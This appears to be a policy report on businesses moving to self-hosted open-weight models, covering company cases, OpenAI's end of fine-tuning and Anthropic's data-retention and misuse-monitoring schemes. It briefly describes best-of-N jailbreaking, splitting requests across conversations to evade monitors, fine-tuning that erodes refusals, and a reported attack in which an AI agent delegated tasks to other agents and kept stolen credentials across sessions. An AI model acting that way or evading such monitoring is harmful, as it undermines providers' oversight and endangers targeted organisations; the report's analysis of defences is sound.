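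Rapid growth in AI spending led Tinder to send some requests from non-technical users to open-weight models. In January 2026 the company expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July its spending had reached an annual rate of $10 million. Vinay Kuruvila, its chief technology officer, said he didn't want to see another tenfold rise. Spending that grows tenfold in six months doubles about every eight weeks, so a closed provider that halved its prices would have offset only about two months of Tinder's growth in spending.

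Kuruvila considers the current frontier models good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, and he sees no reason to pay extra for closed models once open ones reach the same level. He gives no indication that better privacy terms or a fine-tuning service would change his mind.

The start-up Lindy dropped Anthropic's tools altogether in favour of DeepSeek's V4 models, Fortune (2026) reported in a July article about businesses turning to cheaper Chinese models. Lindy could have done this through a hosted service, without renting any GPUs.

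Stripe looks like a clearer case of self-hosting. According to Carey's summary of the Mozilla report, Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% after moving to open models running on vLLM, a program for serving models efficiently. It now handles 50 million requests a day with a third of the GPUs it needed before. The drop in GPUs suggests that Stripe was already running models on its own hardware, so much of the saving may have come from better software rather than from leaving a closed provider.

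Digital Realty is the only company in the table that puts data protection first. It has built an internal chat system on open-weight models and switches between these and commercial closed models depending on how sensitive the task is. Scott Wallace, a senior director there, says customer data does not go into outside frontier models. The company also rents out data-centre space, so it benefits when other firms keep their AI on private infrastructure.

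### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the most closely documented company accounts in November, after a seven-month investigation with the House Select Committee on China into why American companies use Chinese models. The two committees' Republican chairmen obtained documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies were adopting the models because of cost, customisation and near-frontier performance.

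The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) shows that when the chairmen wrote to DoorDash in July, before finishing their investigation, they already recognised that Chinese models could offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization". The companies' evidence may well have confirmed this view.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US service provider's infrastructure, which could mean either self-hosting on rented GPUs or hosted inference. One model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

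Airbnb's motive is clearer. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg in 2025 that Airbnb used OpenAI's latest models but not much in production, because other models were faster and cheaper. CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports that Airbnb was using 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google. Airbnb still used closed models but found them a poor choice for answering large numbers of routine questions.

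DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each. That is a low threshold, since $5,000 would pay for only about two and a half months on one H100. Replacing one model that is embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could move most other uses almost immediately. Its chief technology officer, Andy Fang, has also said publicly that a Moonshot model gave "better quality" at a "cheaper cost".

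Anysphere built Composer 2, its main coding model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere wanted a foundation for its own product, unlike AT&T, which wanted to process the same documents for less money.

The chairmen say that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track because a company can download weights without any commercial relationship with their developer. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending figures can therefore miss a great deal of use. But the difficulty here is knowing which models companies run, which can be hard even when a host monitors every request. The chairmen recommend a list of the AI components in each product, which would help trace models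 but wouldn't let anyone see or stop misuse.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen also recommend a national effort to build American open-weight models. In the ranking they cite, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If the effort succeeded, companies would have a domestic model to download and might self-host more. The chairmen want to reduce dependence on China, and they evidently doubt that better terms from OpenAI or Anthropic would be enough.

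### What these accounts leave out

The companies in the House investigation were answering politicians who disapproved of their conduct, so they had good reason to stress that the models ran on American machines and that most would be easy to replace. Other executives were speaking to journalists or investors, who like to hear that a company is controlling its costs. Executives mentioned open-weight or open-source models about six times as often in earnings calls and investor conferences in August and September 2026 as a year earlier, according to secondhand figures from the research platform AlphaSense. A large customer that talks openly about leaving may also be hoping for a discount from its current provider.

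A company that self-hosts a model to avoid a provider's usage rules is unlikely to say so to a newspaper. It can cite cost instead, which may be a real reason but not the only one.

Journalists also choose striking cases. A company that moves everything from Claude to DeepSeek is more likely to be covered than one that tries an open model for a month and gives up. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), which draws on interviews from August, gives a less dramatic picture. Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC had seen much interest among clients but no use at scale. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, called the growth in business spending on open-weight models "marginal but meaningful". Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, was still using mostly Anthropic's and Amazon's models.

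Some companies keep their use of open-weight models quiet, as Anysphere did at first. Nathan Lambert, who tracks downloads of open models, told The Wire China (2025) that the public examples were "just the tip of the iceberg". He had heard of many other prominent start-ups training models on top of Chinese ones. The published cases could therefore understate how many companies use open weights for some of their work, even if they exaggerate how completely companies switch.

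The timing of the switches also has more than one possible explanation. Startmag, an Italian business site, cites CNBC as saying that several OpenAI and Anthropic services for businesses had moved from fixed subscriptions to charging by use, which raised many customers' bills. This happened while open models were improving. A company that says it left because of cost may have been reacting to the new billing, a cheaper rival or its own growing use, and companies rarely distinguish between these reasons.

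### Which wants an access offer could meet

Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, told Kulp that two groups of businesses are most interested in open models: firms in heavily regulated industries such as finance and health care, which want to keep data on their own premises, and firms that have finished experimenting and want to cut the cost of running AI at scale. The company accounts fit this division fairly well, and most of the prominent ones come from the second group.

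Research access, privacy terms and fine-tuning would do little for Tinder or Lindy, but a cheaper closed model might help. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hurried out lower-priced models in response. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything sells an app-building platform, told Gillin that using frontier models for everything was like "chartering a jet to cross the street". But this kind of price competition is mostly between hosted services, so a closed provider could win back a good deal of business without much reducing self-hosting.

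Some customers worry more about unpredictable prices than about high ones. Smartsheet's chief executive, Rajeev Singh, told Kulp that most software vendors were probably considering open-weight models as a hedge against volatile token prices. A long-term price guarantee from a closed provider would address that concern.

A fine-tuning service is more likely to attract companies that adapt models to a narrow task. Airbnb's case summaries are a good example because the work is repetitive and Airbnb has plenty of past cases to train on. AT&T also tunes its models, but its main concern is the cost of each token, so it would have no reason to choose a tuned closed model that cost ten times as much to run as an equally good open one.

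Better fine-tuning tools from closed providers are less likely to satisfy companies that build their own models as products. According to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, Harvey trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 further to make its first in-house legal model, Harvey Tenet, and reported good early results on both legal work and cost. A closed provider could let Harvey fine-tune a model, but it would still own the weights and could raise the price or launch its own legal product. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that one attraction of open weights was avoiding the risk of a lab creating a competing product.

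None of the companies mentions research access. Developers who want to learn how models work might use it, but only if it let them examine the model's internals, which ordinary customers can rarely do.

Of the reasons for self-hosting, privacy is the one closed providers can most clearly address. Mozilla already counts security certification, compliance with American health-privacy rules and zero data retention among the areas where closed models lead, because providers bundle them with their models. A hospital that self-hosts only because it fears a provider will keep its records might accept such terms. Digital Realty probably wouldn't, because it doesn't allow customer data to reach an outside model at all. It might accept a closed model installed on its own infrastructure, but the provider would then need a way to monitor a machine that the customer controls.

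## Fine-tuning services: the offer and OpenAI's withdrawal of it

A company that wants a model for one narrow task, such as Airbnb's case summaries, doesn't need to download open weights if a closed provider will fine-tune a model for that task. OpenAI already offered fine-tuning for older models when it extended the service to GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, and it began to withdraw the service in May 2026. If the service kept customers from using open-weight models, its withdrawal should lead some of them to switch. No published figures show such a switch so far, but OpenAI is withdrawing the service in stages, and most customers will not feel the full effect until January 2027.

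### How a closed service works

The customer first prepares examples, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a fine-tuning job needs at least ten examples, and 50 good ones are a sensible start. The customer uploads the examples and chooses a base model. OpenAI trains a copy of that model on them, which takes minutes or hours, and gives the customer a name for the result. The customer's software uses that name in its API requests. The customer never receives the weights, and every request goes through OpenAI's servers.

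Customers fine-tune models partly to save money. A tuned model has already learned instructions that the customer would otherwise repeat in every prompt. The job site Indeed tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write messages explaining its recommendations to job seekers and shortened its prompts by 80%, as OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports. Indeed went from sending under a million of these messages a month to about 20 million.

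Providers restrict fine-tuning because it changes a model's weights, which can weaken the model's training to refuse harmful requests even when the customer means no harm. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it screened the training examples with its moderation software and a filter based on GPT-4. OpenAI also tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm, according to its *Vision fine-tuning*. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. It also monitors how customers use the models that pass. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, also screens the examples and tests the finished models.

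These checks also stop some harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that OpenAI rejected clean training data as unsafe without explaining why. Another complains that they paid to perfect a dataset and OpenAI blocked the same data a month later. Tuning an open-weight model at home involves no such checks, which attracts lawful users tired of false alarms as well as people with harmful plans.

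### Tuning an open model instead

People can fine-tune an open-weight model on machines they control, or pay a company to run the training. Thinking Machines Lab offers one such service, Tinker, which opened to everyone in December 2025. A customer writes the training procedure as a simple program for one processor, and Tinker spreads the work over many GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Tinker uses LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA is cheaper than retraining the whole model but often gives worse results, although Thinking Machines says its own version can match full fine-tuning. Microsoft also uses LoRA to tune closed models, so Tinker's use of it need not create much difference in quality between open and closed tuning.

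| | OpenAI's service | Tinker | Machines the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | The methods OpenAI supports for each model | The user's own procedure, within LoRA | Any |
| Who else handles the examples | OpenAI | Thinking Machines | Nobody, or a cloud company that rents out the machine |
| What the user pays for | Tokens, in training and in use | Training, storage and then hosting or hardware | Hardware and engineers' time |
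| Can the user take the model elsewhere? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How long the model lasts | Until OpenAI shuts down its base model | As long as the user keeps a copy of it and its base | The same |

By 2026, OpenAI offered a narrow choice of fine-tuning methods. One participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another forum thread, complained that ordinary training on examples was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. OpenAI promised not to share customers' data or train other models on it, but customers still had to upload their examples. Tinker's customers also send their data to an outside company. An organisation that can't let its data leave its own systems has to do the training itself.

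OpenAI's prices suited small customers best. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) lists training at $25 per million tokens, so a job of three million tokens cost $75. Using the tuned model cost $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At eight input tokens for each output token, that averages $5 per million, so the $2,000 a month needed to rent an H100 would have bought 400 million tokens. A firm that used fewer tokens than that each month had no cost reason to rent its own GPU. Azure suits such firms less well because, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, it charges by the hour for every tuned model a customer keeps running, even if nobody uses it.

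Tuning a small open model can also be cheap. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines, its Inkling 2 Small model tuned Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B by itself, including preparing the data, comparing training methods and fixing errors. This took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). The tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than the original's. A company without machine-learning engineers may soon be able to tune an open model this way, which would remove one of the main conveniences of a closed service.

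### A supervised service that supplies self-hosters

Tinker's customers may download the weights they train. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* gives the command for exporting them and explains how to merge an adapter into a complete model or run it on top of its base model. The company also provides a command that uploads the adapter directly to Hugging Face, where the customer can make it public.

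Thinking Machines can therefore supervise the training but may be unable to monitor the finished model. While the job runs on its servers, the company could inspect the training examples and refuse the work. It can also monitor customers who then use the model through Tinker, since that inference runs on a hosted service. But if a customer downloads the adapter and runs it on a private GPU, a supervised service has helped to build an unmonitored deployment. Whether Tinker raises or lowers unmonitored use depends on how many customers download their weights, and on how many of those would have managed the training without it.

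Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the release of a model as irreversible and favours staged releases, with safety tests before each step. The company can't recall a customer's downloaded copy either. But if the customer tuned a model that was already public, the download adds only the effect of the tuning, which poses little danger in, for example, a model that summarises insurance claims.

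Tinker also helps to pay for new open weights. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, with all 975 billion parameters free to download. Fortune reported that the company did not aim to make money from Inkling and earned its revenue from Tinker. A closed provider has an incentive to withhold weights, because a customer who can download a tuned model may stop paying for it.

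### OpenAI's expansion and withdrawal

By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the company predicted that the vast majority of organisations would develop customised models. In August 2024 it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to all paying developers, calling it one of the most requested features. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and a later version of it give the schedule for closing the service.

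| Date | What OpenAI scheduled |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |
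| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, with their tuned versions |

A model that a customer tunes on the last permitted day will therefore work for eight days. In May, OpenAI promised only that tuned models would last as long as their base models, and it had not yet set an end date for the main GPT-4.1 models. One forum participant expected six months' notice, which is the minimum in OpenAI's policy for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI gave three months' notice on 14 October, with no explanation in the schedule. It says there that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a retired model.

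*Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026), a developer's essay, compares a tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is easy to create but hard to keep up to date. Open models partly share this problem, since an adapter trained for one base model generally won't fit the next. But someone who has both the base model and the adapter can decide when to update them, or whether to update them at all.

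### Why OpenAI ended the service

In an email to developers, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer tasks need fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for the shutdown in the email.

Falling demand is a believable reason, but OpenAI's own choices may have helped reduce demand. The company never added its GPT-5 models to the public fine-tuning service, so a customer in 2026 could either tune a model from the previous year or write prompts for a much better one. Many would have chosen prompts even if they wanted to tune the better model. Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in a private preview, which suggests that some customers still want to tune newer models. One forum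 participant guessed that OpenAI was short of GPUs, but offered no evidence.

The specialists Sawers cites mostly agreed that ordinary companies had lost interest in fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money compared with good prompts and tools. According to Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, a few firms such as Cursor and Cognition train more than ever on their own GPU clusters, while everyone else improves the software around the model. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for that surrounding software, so his selection of specialists may favor that approach.

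Some users disagreed. One who had tuned GPT-4.1 to play fictional characters wrote in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieved documents were not enough for a consistent personality. Another participant in the same position asked about alternatives. A developer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought the decision removed much of OpenAI's appeal. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) makes the broader objection that big labs now train their models for a few uses and for their own tools, which makes the models less general. If so, better prompts will replace fine-tuning more easily for coding than for unusual tasks.

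### Where the customers could go

A customer who follows OpenAI's advice and goes back to prompting stays on a monitored service, but the added cost depends on request volume. If fine-tuning cut a firm's prompt tokens by 80%, as it did for Indeed, the firm must send five times as many without it. That hardly matters to a firm with a thousand requests a day, but one with millions may look for a cheaper model. High-volume firms are also best able to keep a rented GPU busy, so they are the most likely to switch to self-hosting.

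Other closed services also offer fine-tuning. In May 2026, according to Sawers, businesses could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Amazon also offers customisation of its own Nova models. Microsoft's service was the easiest to move to, since it tuned the same GPT models and invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and existing code. Under Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule, new customers could tune GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2026. Existing customers at that date could train until at least April 2027 and use the tuned models until October 2027. If Microsoft kept to these dates, it stopped accepting new customers on the same day that OpenAI announced the end date for tuned GPT-4.1 models.

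Customers can't take their tuned models with them on any of these routes, because only OpenAI holds the weights. They can reuse their training examples, but they have to train and test again. Doing that with Gemini or Claude is about as much work as tuning an open model. A tuned model normally gives a customer a reason to stay with its provider, and OpenAI is removing that reason for all its tuning customers at once.

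A move to an open model doesn't necessarily mean self-hosting. Microsoft tunes Alibaba's Qwen-32B, Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the same platform as closed models, so Microsoft still hosts a customer who switches between them. Harvey, the legal AI company, has customised both kinds of model. In 2024 OpenAI built it a case-law model, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal data, and 97% of the time lawyers preferred that model's answers to GPT-4's. Two years later Harvey built its in-house model on the open model Kimi K3. The closure of OpenAI's self-serve platform doesn't explain the change, because the 2024 model was a joint project with OpenAI's researchers and wasn't built through that platform.

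### What the numbers can show so far

Fine-tuning customers were probably too few for their departure to be visible in overall figures. davevoutila (2026) reports in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft blog post, that hundreds of customers had together used trillions of tokens on tuned versions of those two models. Even if 200 customers had used nine trillion tokens, the average would be 45 billion each, which one fully loaded H100 running gpt-oss-120b could process in about two months. The average customer's work would therefore fit on a single GPU, though a few large customers may account for most of the tokens.

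OpenAI had more customers, but has published no recent count. Suppose 5,000 organisations were still using tuned models in May 2026 and one in ten moved to its own machines. That would add 500 unmonitored deployments, equal to about 3% of the exposed Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues found on a single day. Those servers are a small part of all self-hosting. Nobody would notice a change this small in download counts or internet scans.

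Growth at Tinker would be better evidence, but few figures are public. In November 2026, Simplify's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile on a jobs site, repeated a report that the company earned more than $100 million a year. There is no comparable figure from before May, so we can't tell whether growth sped up when OpenAI closed its service to newcomers. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reports talks in September to raise $5 billion to $6 billion. Investors evidently expect demand for customised models, but the talks aren't evidence of where the customers come from. Better open models appeared in the same months and would have attracted business to Tinker anyway.

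The timing also weakens the test. On 7 May, OpenAI turned away only organisations that had never used the service, and nobody knows how many would have joined. The July restriction affected organisations that had left their tuned models idle for two months and so had little to replace. In October, some active customers lost older models, but they could still train replacements on GPT-4.1. Most organisations that depend on the service have until 14 January 2027 to choose between prompting, another closed provider and open weights.

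Researchers could measure that choice because Microsoft's deadline is later. From January to October 2027, Azure customers should still have tuned GPT-4.1 models, while OpenAI's former customers have none. If OpenAI's former customers move to self-hosting faster, the service had probably kept some of them from doing so. Because the groups differ in size and in how much they rely on Microsoft, researchers would need to compare each group's change in self-hosting since before January and ask customers where their models now run.

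## Enterprise privacy terms and the monitoring they give up

In June 2026, Anthropic made its privacy terms less favorable to business customers, then partly reversed the change from September. If bad privacy terms push businesses into self-hosting, some should have started running their own models that summer. Many customers complained, and some refused to use the new models, but the published accounts include no named customer that switched to running models on its own machines because of the change.

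### What the terms promise

Providers ordinarily keep a record of each customer's requests, often for 30 days, which lets their automated systems and sometimes their staff review them later. Under zero data retention (ZDR), they don't keep that record.

Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, even when the customer has ZDR. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which check requests for signs of misuse. ZDR does not cover features that need storage. For example, Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and the records of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

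Regional processing determines where a provider handles data, but not how long the provider keeps it. A German bank could have all its requests processed in Europe and the provider could still store its prompts for 30 days. On Amazon's Bedrock, customers set retention separately for each region. If Bedrock sends a request to another region for processing, any retained copy stays in that other region, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

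With customer-controlled storage, the log is still kept, but in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with keys the customer holds. This differs from self-hosting because the model still runs on the servers of the provider or its cloud partner. Every prompt therefore leaves the customer's systems, and the provider's software must be able to read the log to check it.

### Why checking one request at a time misses some attacks

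Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and later about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer might ask either question for good reasons. If both questions came in one conversation, a ZDR provider would probably notice the combination, because the customer's software normally resends the earlier messages with each new one. The attacker avoids this by starting a new conversation.

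Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in 10,000 is planning a break-in, and that an attacker is three times as likely as anyone else to ask each of ten questions. After a customer asks one of them, the chance that the customer is an attacker is about 0.03%, far too low to justify blocking anything. If the customer asks all ten and the provider can look at them together, the initial odds rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, assuming the questions are independent of one another, and the chance becomes about 86%. If the provider deletes each question before the next one arrives, its estimate stays at about 0.03%.

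Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will work about 95% of the time. This attack should be easier to catch under ZDR than Houze's attack, because many failed attempts would set off a classifier, and Anthropic keeps the classifier results. Stored prompts matter more when no single request looks suspicious, or when the attacker spreads requests over many accounts.

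*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites one such attack that Anthropic described in September. In that operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Anthropic's rule and the objections to it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. It designated both as "covered models", its term for models whose capabilities call for extra safeguards. That day, Anthropic's *Covered Models* said the company would keep prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days on every platform that offered them, including other companies' clouds. Customers with zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements could keep using older Claude models under their existing terms. Forrester's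 *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned businesses that the rule overrode any ZDR agreement for traffic to the new models, and that they could not opt out.

By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the data. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation, for example after an automated system flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did.

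To use Fable 5 on Bedrock in June, customers had to accept data storage and also choose a setting that let AWS share their data with Anthropic, the model's developer. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had signalled this would become standard for such models. By late November, AWS had replaced the setting. AWS may now review the data itself, but it shares none with Anthropic.

Microsoft was the best-known objector to the retention rule. Two days after the launch, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, though the model was on sale to Microsoft's cloud customers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions, according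 to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for spotting misuse across several requests while continuing to offer ZDR.

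At the start of September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside Fable 5.1. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, and that its discussions included every US bank that regulators consider systemically important to the world economy. Many of these customers accepted the case for monitoring but objected to Anthropic holding the data, because they would have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts if another company stored sensitive information. Some also work under rules about who may read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own employees to review anything suspicious.

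### Anthropic did not drop retention

Some coverage made Anthropic's retreat sound more complete than it was. The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is wrong, although the article describes EFS accurately. The Stack reported more accurately that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can now keep it in their own cloud accounts.

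In late November, Anthropic still applied the 30-day default to all six covered models: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the matching versions of Mythos. Eligible customers could use the Fable models, but not the Mythos models, with ZDR for a limited time while they moved to EFS. This exception covered their own internal applications, and Anthropic reserved the right to change or withdraw it. A company that sells a product built on Claude needs separate terms before it can pass ZDR on to its own customers.

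Under AWS's early November terms, Bedrock customers eligible for EFS get ZDR until 31 December 2026, after which the 30-day rule applies to them too. Those terms predate the public release of EFS, so AWS may have revised them since.

### How the two new systems should work

With EFS, the customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and decides who has access. Claude's prompts and outputs go there, and according to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", an alert without prompts or responses that the customer's security team can load into its usual monitoring software.

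Customers can choose any combination of their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving data. The customer also has to investigate the alerts, so a regulated firm now needs its own staff for that work (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

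OpenAI's design differs mainly in what the provider learns. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert, but not the content. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against an account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the underlying conversation to appeal.

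*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that EFS entered public beta in late November. Eligible organisations could get it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's Foundry platform to follow. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's own version of the service, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leave its environment. A bank that already trusts Amazon with its files can therefore use Claude without another company holding its data.

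Private Safety Processing is harder to classify. OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September. As of early December, there seems to be no public confirmation that either happened.

### What remains unproven

Both companies stress that their employees cannot read the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that this doesn't mean their systems can't, since software has to decrypt a log before scanning it, wherever the log is stored. When that article appeared, neither company had explained how the decryption would work, published its flagging criteria or commissioned a public audit. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible and thinks verification is the hard part (CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026)).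 He also points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, so customers should ask what it retains and where.

The announcements give no figures for how much misuse either system catches or how many false alarms it raises. Customers could accept some uncertainty about privacy because they can inspect their own storage and access logs, but outsiders have no comparable way to check whether the monitoring works.

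It also matters who receives the alert. If a thief is using a bank's Claude account with an employee's stolen password, the bank is the right party to tell, and it has every reason to act. But if the customer is a front company set up by fraudsters, the alert warns the fraudsters. OpenAI's signal addresses this, because OpenAI can close the account without reading the conversation. Anthropic says its alerts go to the customer and doesn't mention a similar signal to itself, although its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover traffic under the temporary ZDR arrangement. Eligibility checks should keep out most front companies, at least while the eligible companies are largely banks and well-known businesses.

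Storing each company's logs separately may create another gap in monitoring. Anthropic justified its June rule partly by the need to compare activity across accounts. An attacker who steals passwords from three companies will leave traces in three logs, each encrypted with a different company's keys and perhaps stored in a different cloud. Anthropic hasn't said whether EFS can connect those traces.

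### Where the dissatisfied customers went

A business that rejected the June rule could use an older Claude model, switch to another closed provider or run an open-weight model itself. Only the last option would add to unmonitored use.

Microsoft's employees mostly had the first two choices. Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the model menu in its internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but kept the other Claude models because they ran under ZDR (The Free Press Journal). TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft also told employees to use its own alternatives. All of these options are hosted services.

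The evidence that customers would switch to a rival is weaker. In *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, a forum thread from June, one user called OpenAI's models on Bedrock an easy switch. Another replied that Bedrock didn't offer full zero data retention for those either. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, guessed on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue" (Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*). Anthropic did change course, but that doesn't show it had lost revenue. It might have acted on the complaints alone, or to match OpenAI.

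*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but doesn't say how many or what they used instead. There are complaints, a reported restriction at one large company, a cancelled test and an executive's forecast, but no data on how many customers left or where they went. Traffic figures are unlikely to show this either, because Anthropic withdrew both models for an unrelated reason on 12 June, only three days after the rule took effect.

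The episode was also unlikely to cause much self-hosting, because the rule withheld a new model from ZDR customers without taking away any they already had. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8 with no retention, and even in July the best open-weight model only tied with it on the Artificial Analysis index. A bank that wanted privacy would have gained little in quality by buying GPUs. It would have had a much stronger reason to leave if Anthropic had ended ZDR for all its models. The lack of known departures therefore doesn't show that privacy terms have no effect on self-hosting.

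Customers' statements about EFS also suggest that better terms may bring in new use more than they draw customers away from self-hosting. One customer quoted by Anthropic says the safeguards let it apply AI in parts of its business where it could not before. Stripe says EFS will let it use the covered models while keeping the logs in its own AWS account. Stripe apparently also runs open-weight models on GPUs it controls, and its statement doesn't suggest it will give them up. These statements are weak evidence because Anthropic chose them for its own announcement, but it had good reason to include a customer that had abandoned self-hosting if it could find one.

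### The 2025 preservation order

A 2025 court order might have provided a better test. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased themselves. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers because it had never stored their data.

The order came from outside and worsened the terms for some customers but not others. Researchers could in principle have checked whether customers without zero data retention (ZDR) moved to self-hosting faster than those with it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the order provides no evidence about how privacy terms affect customers' behaviour.

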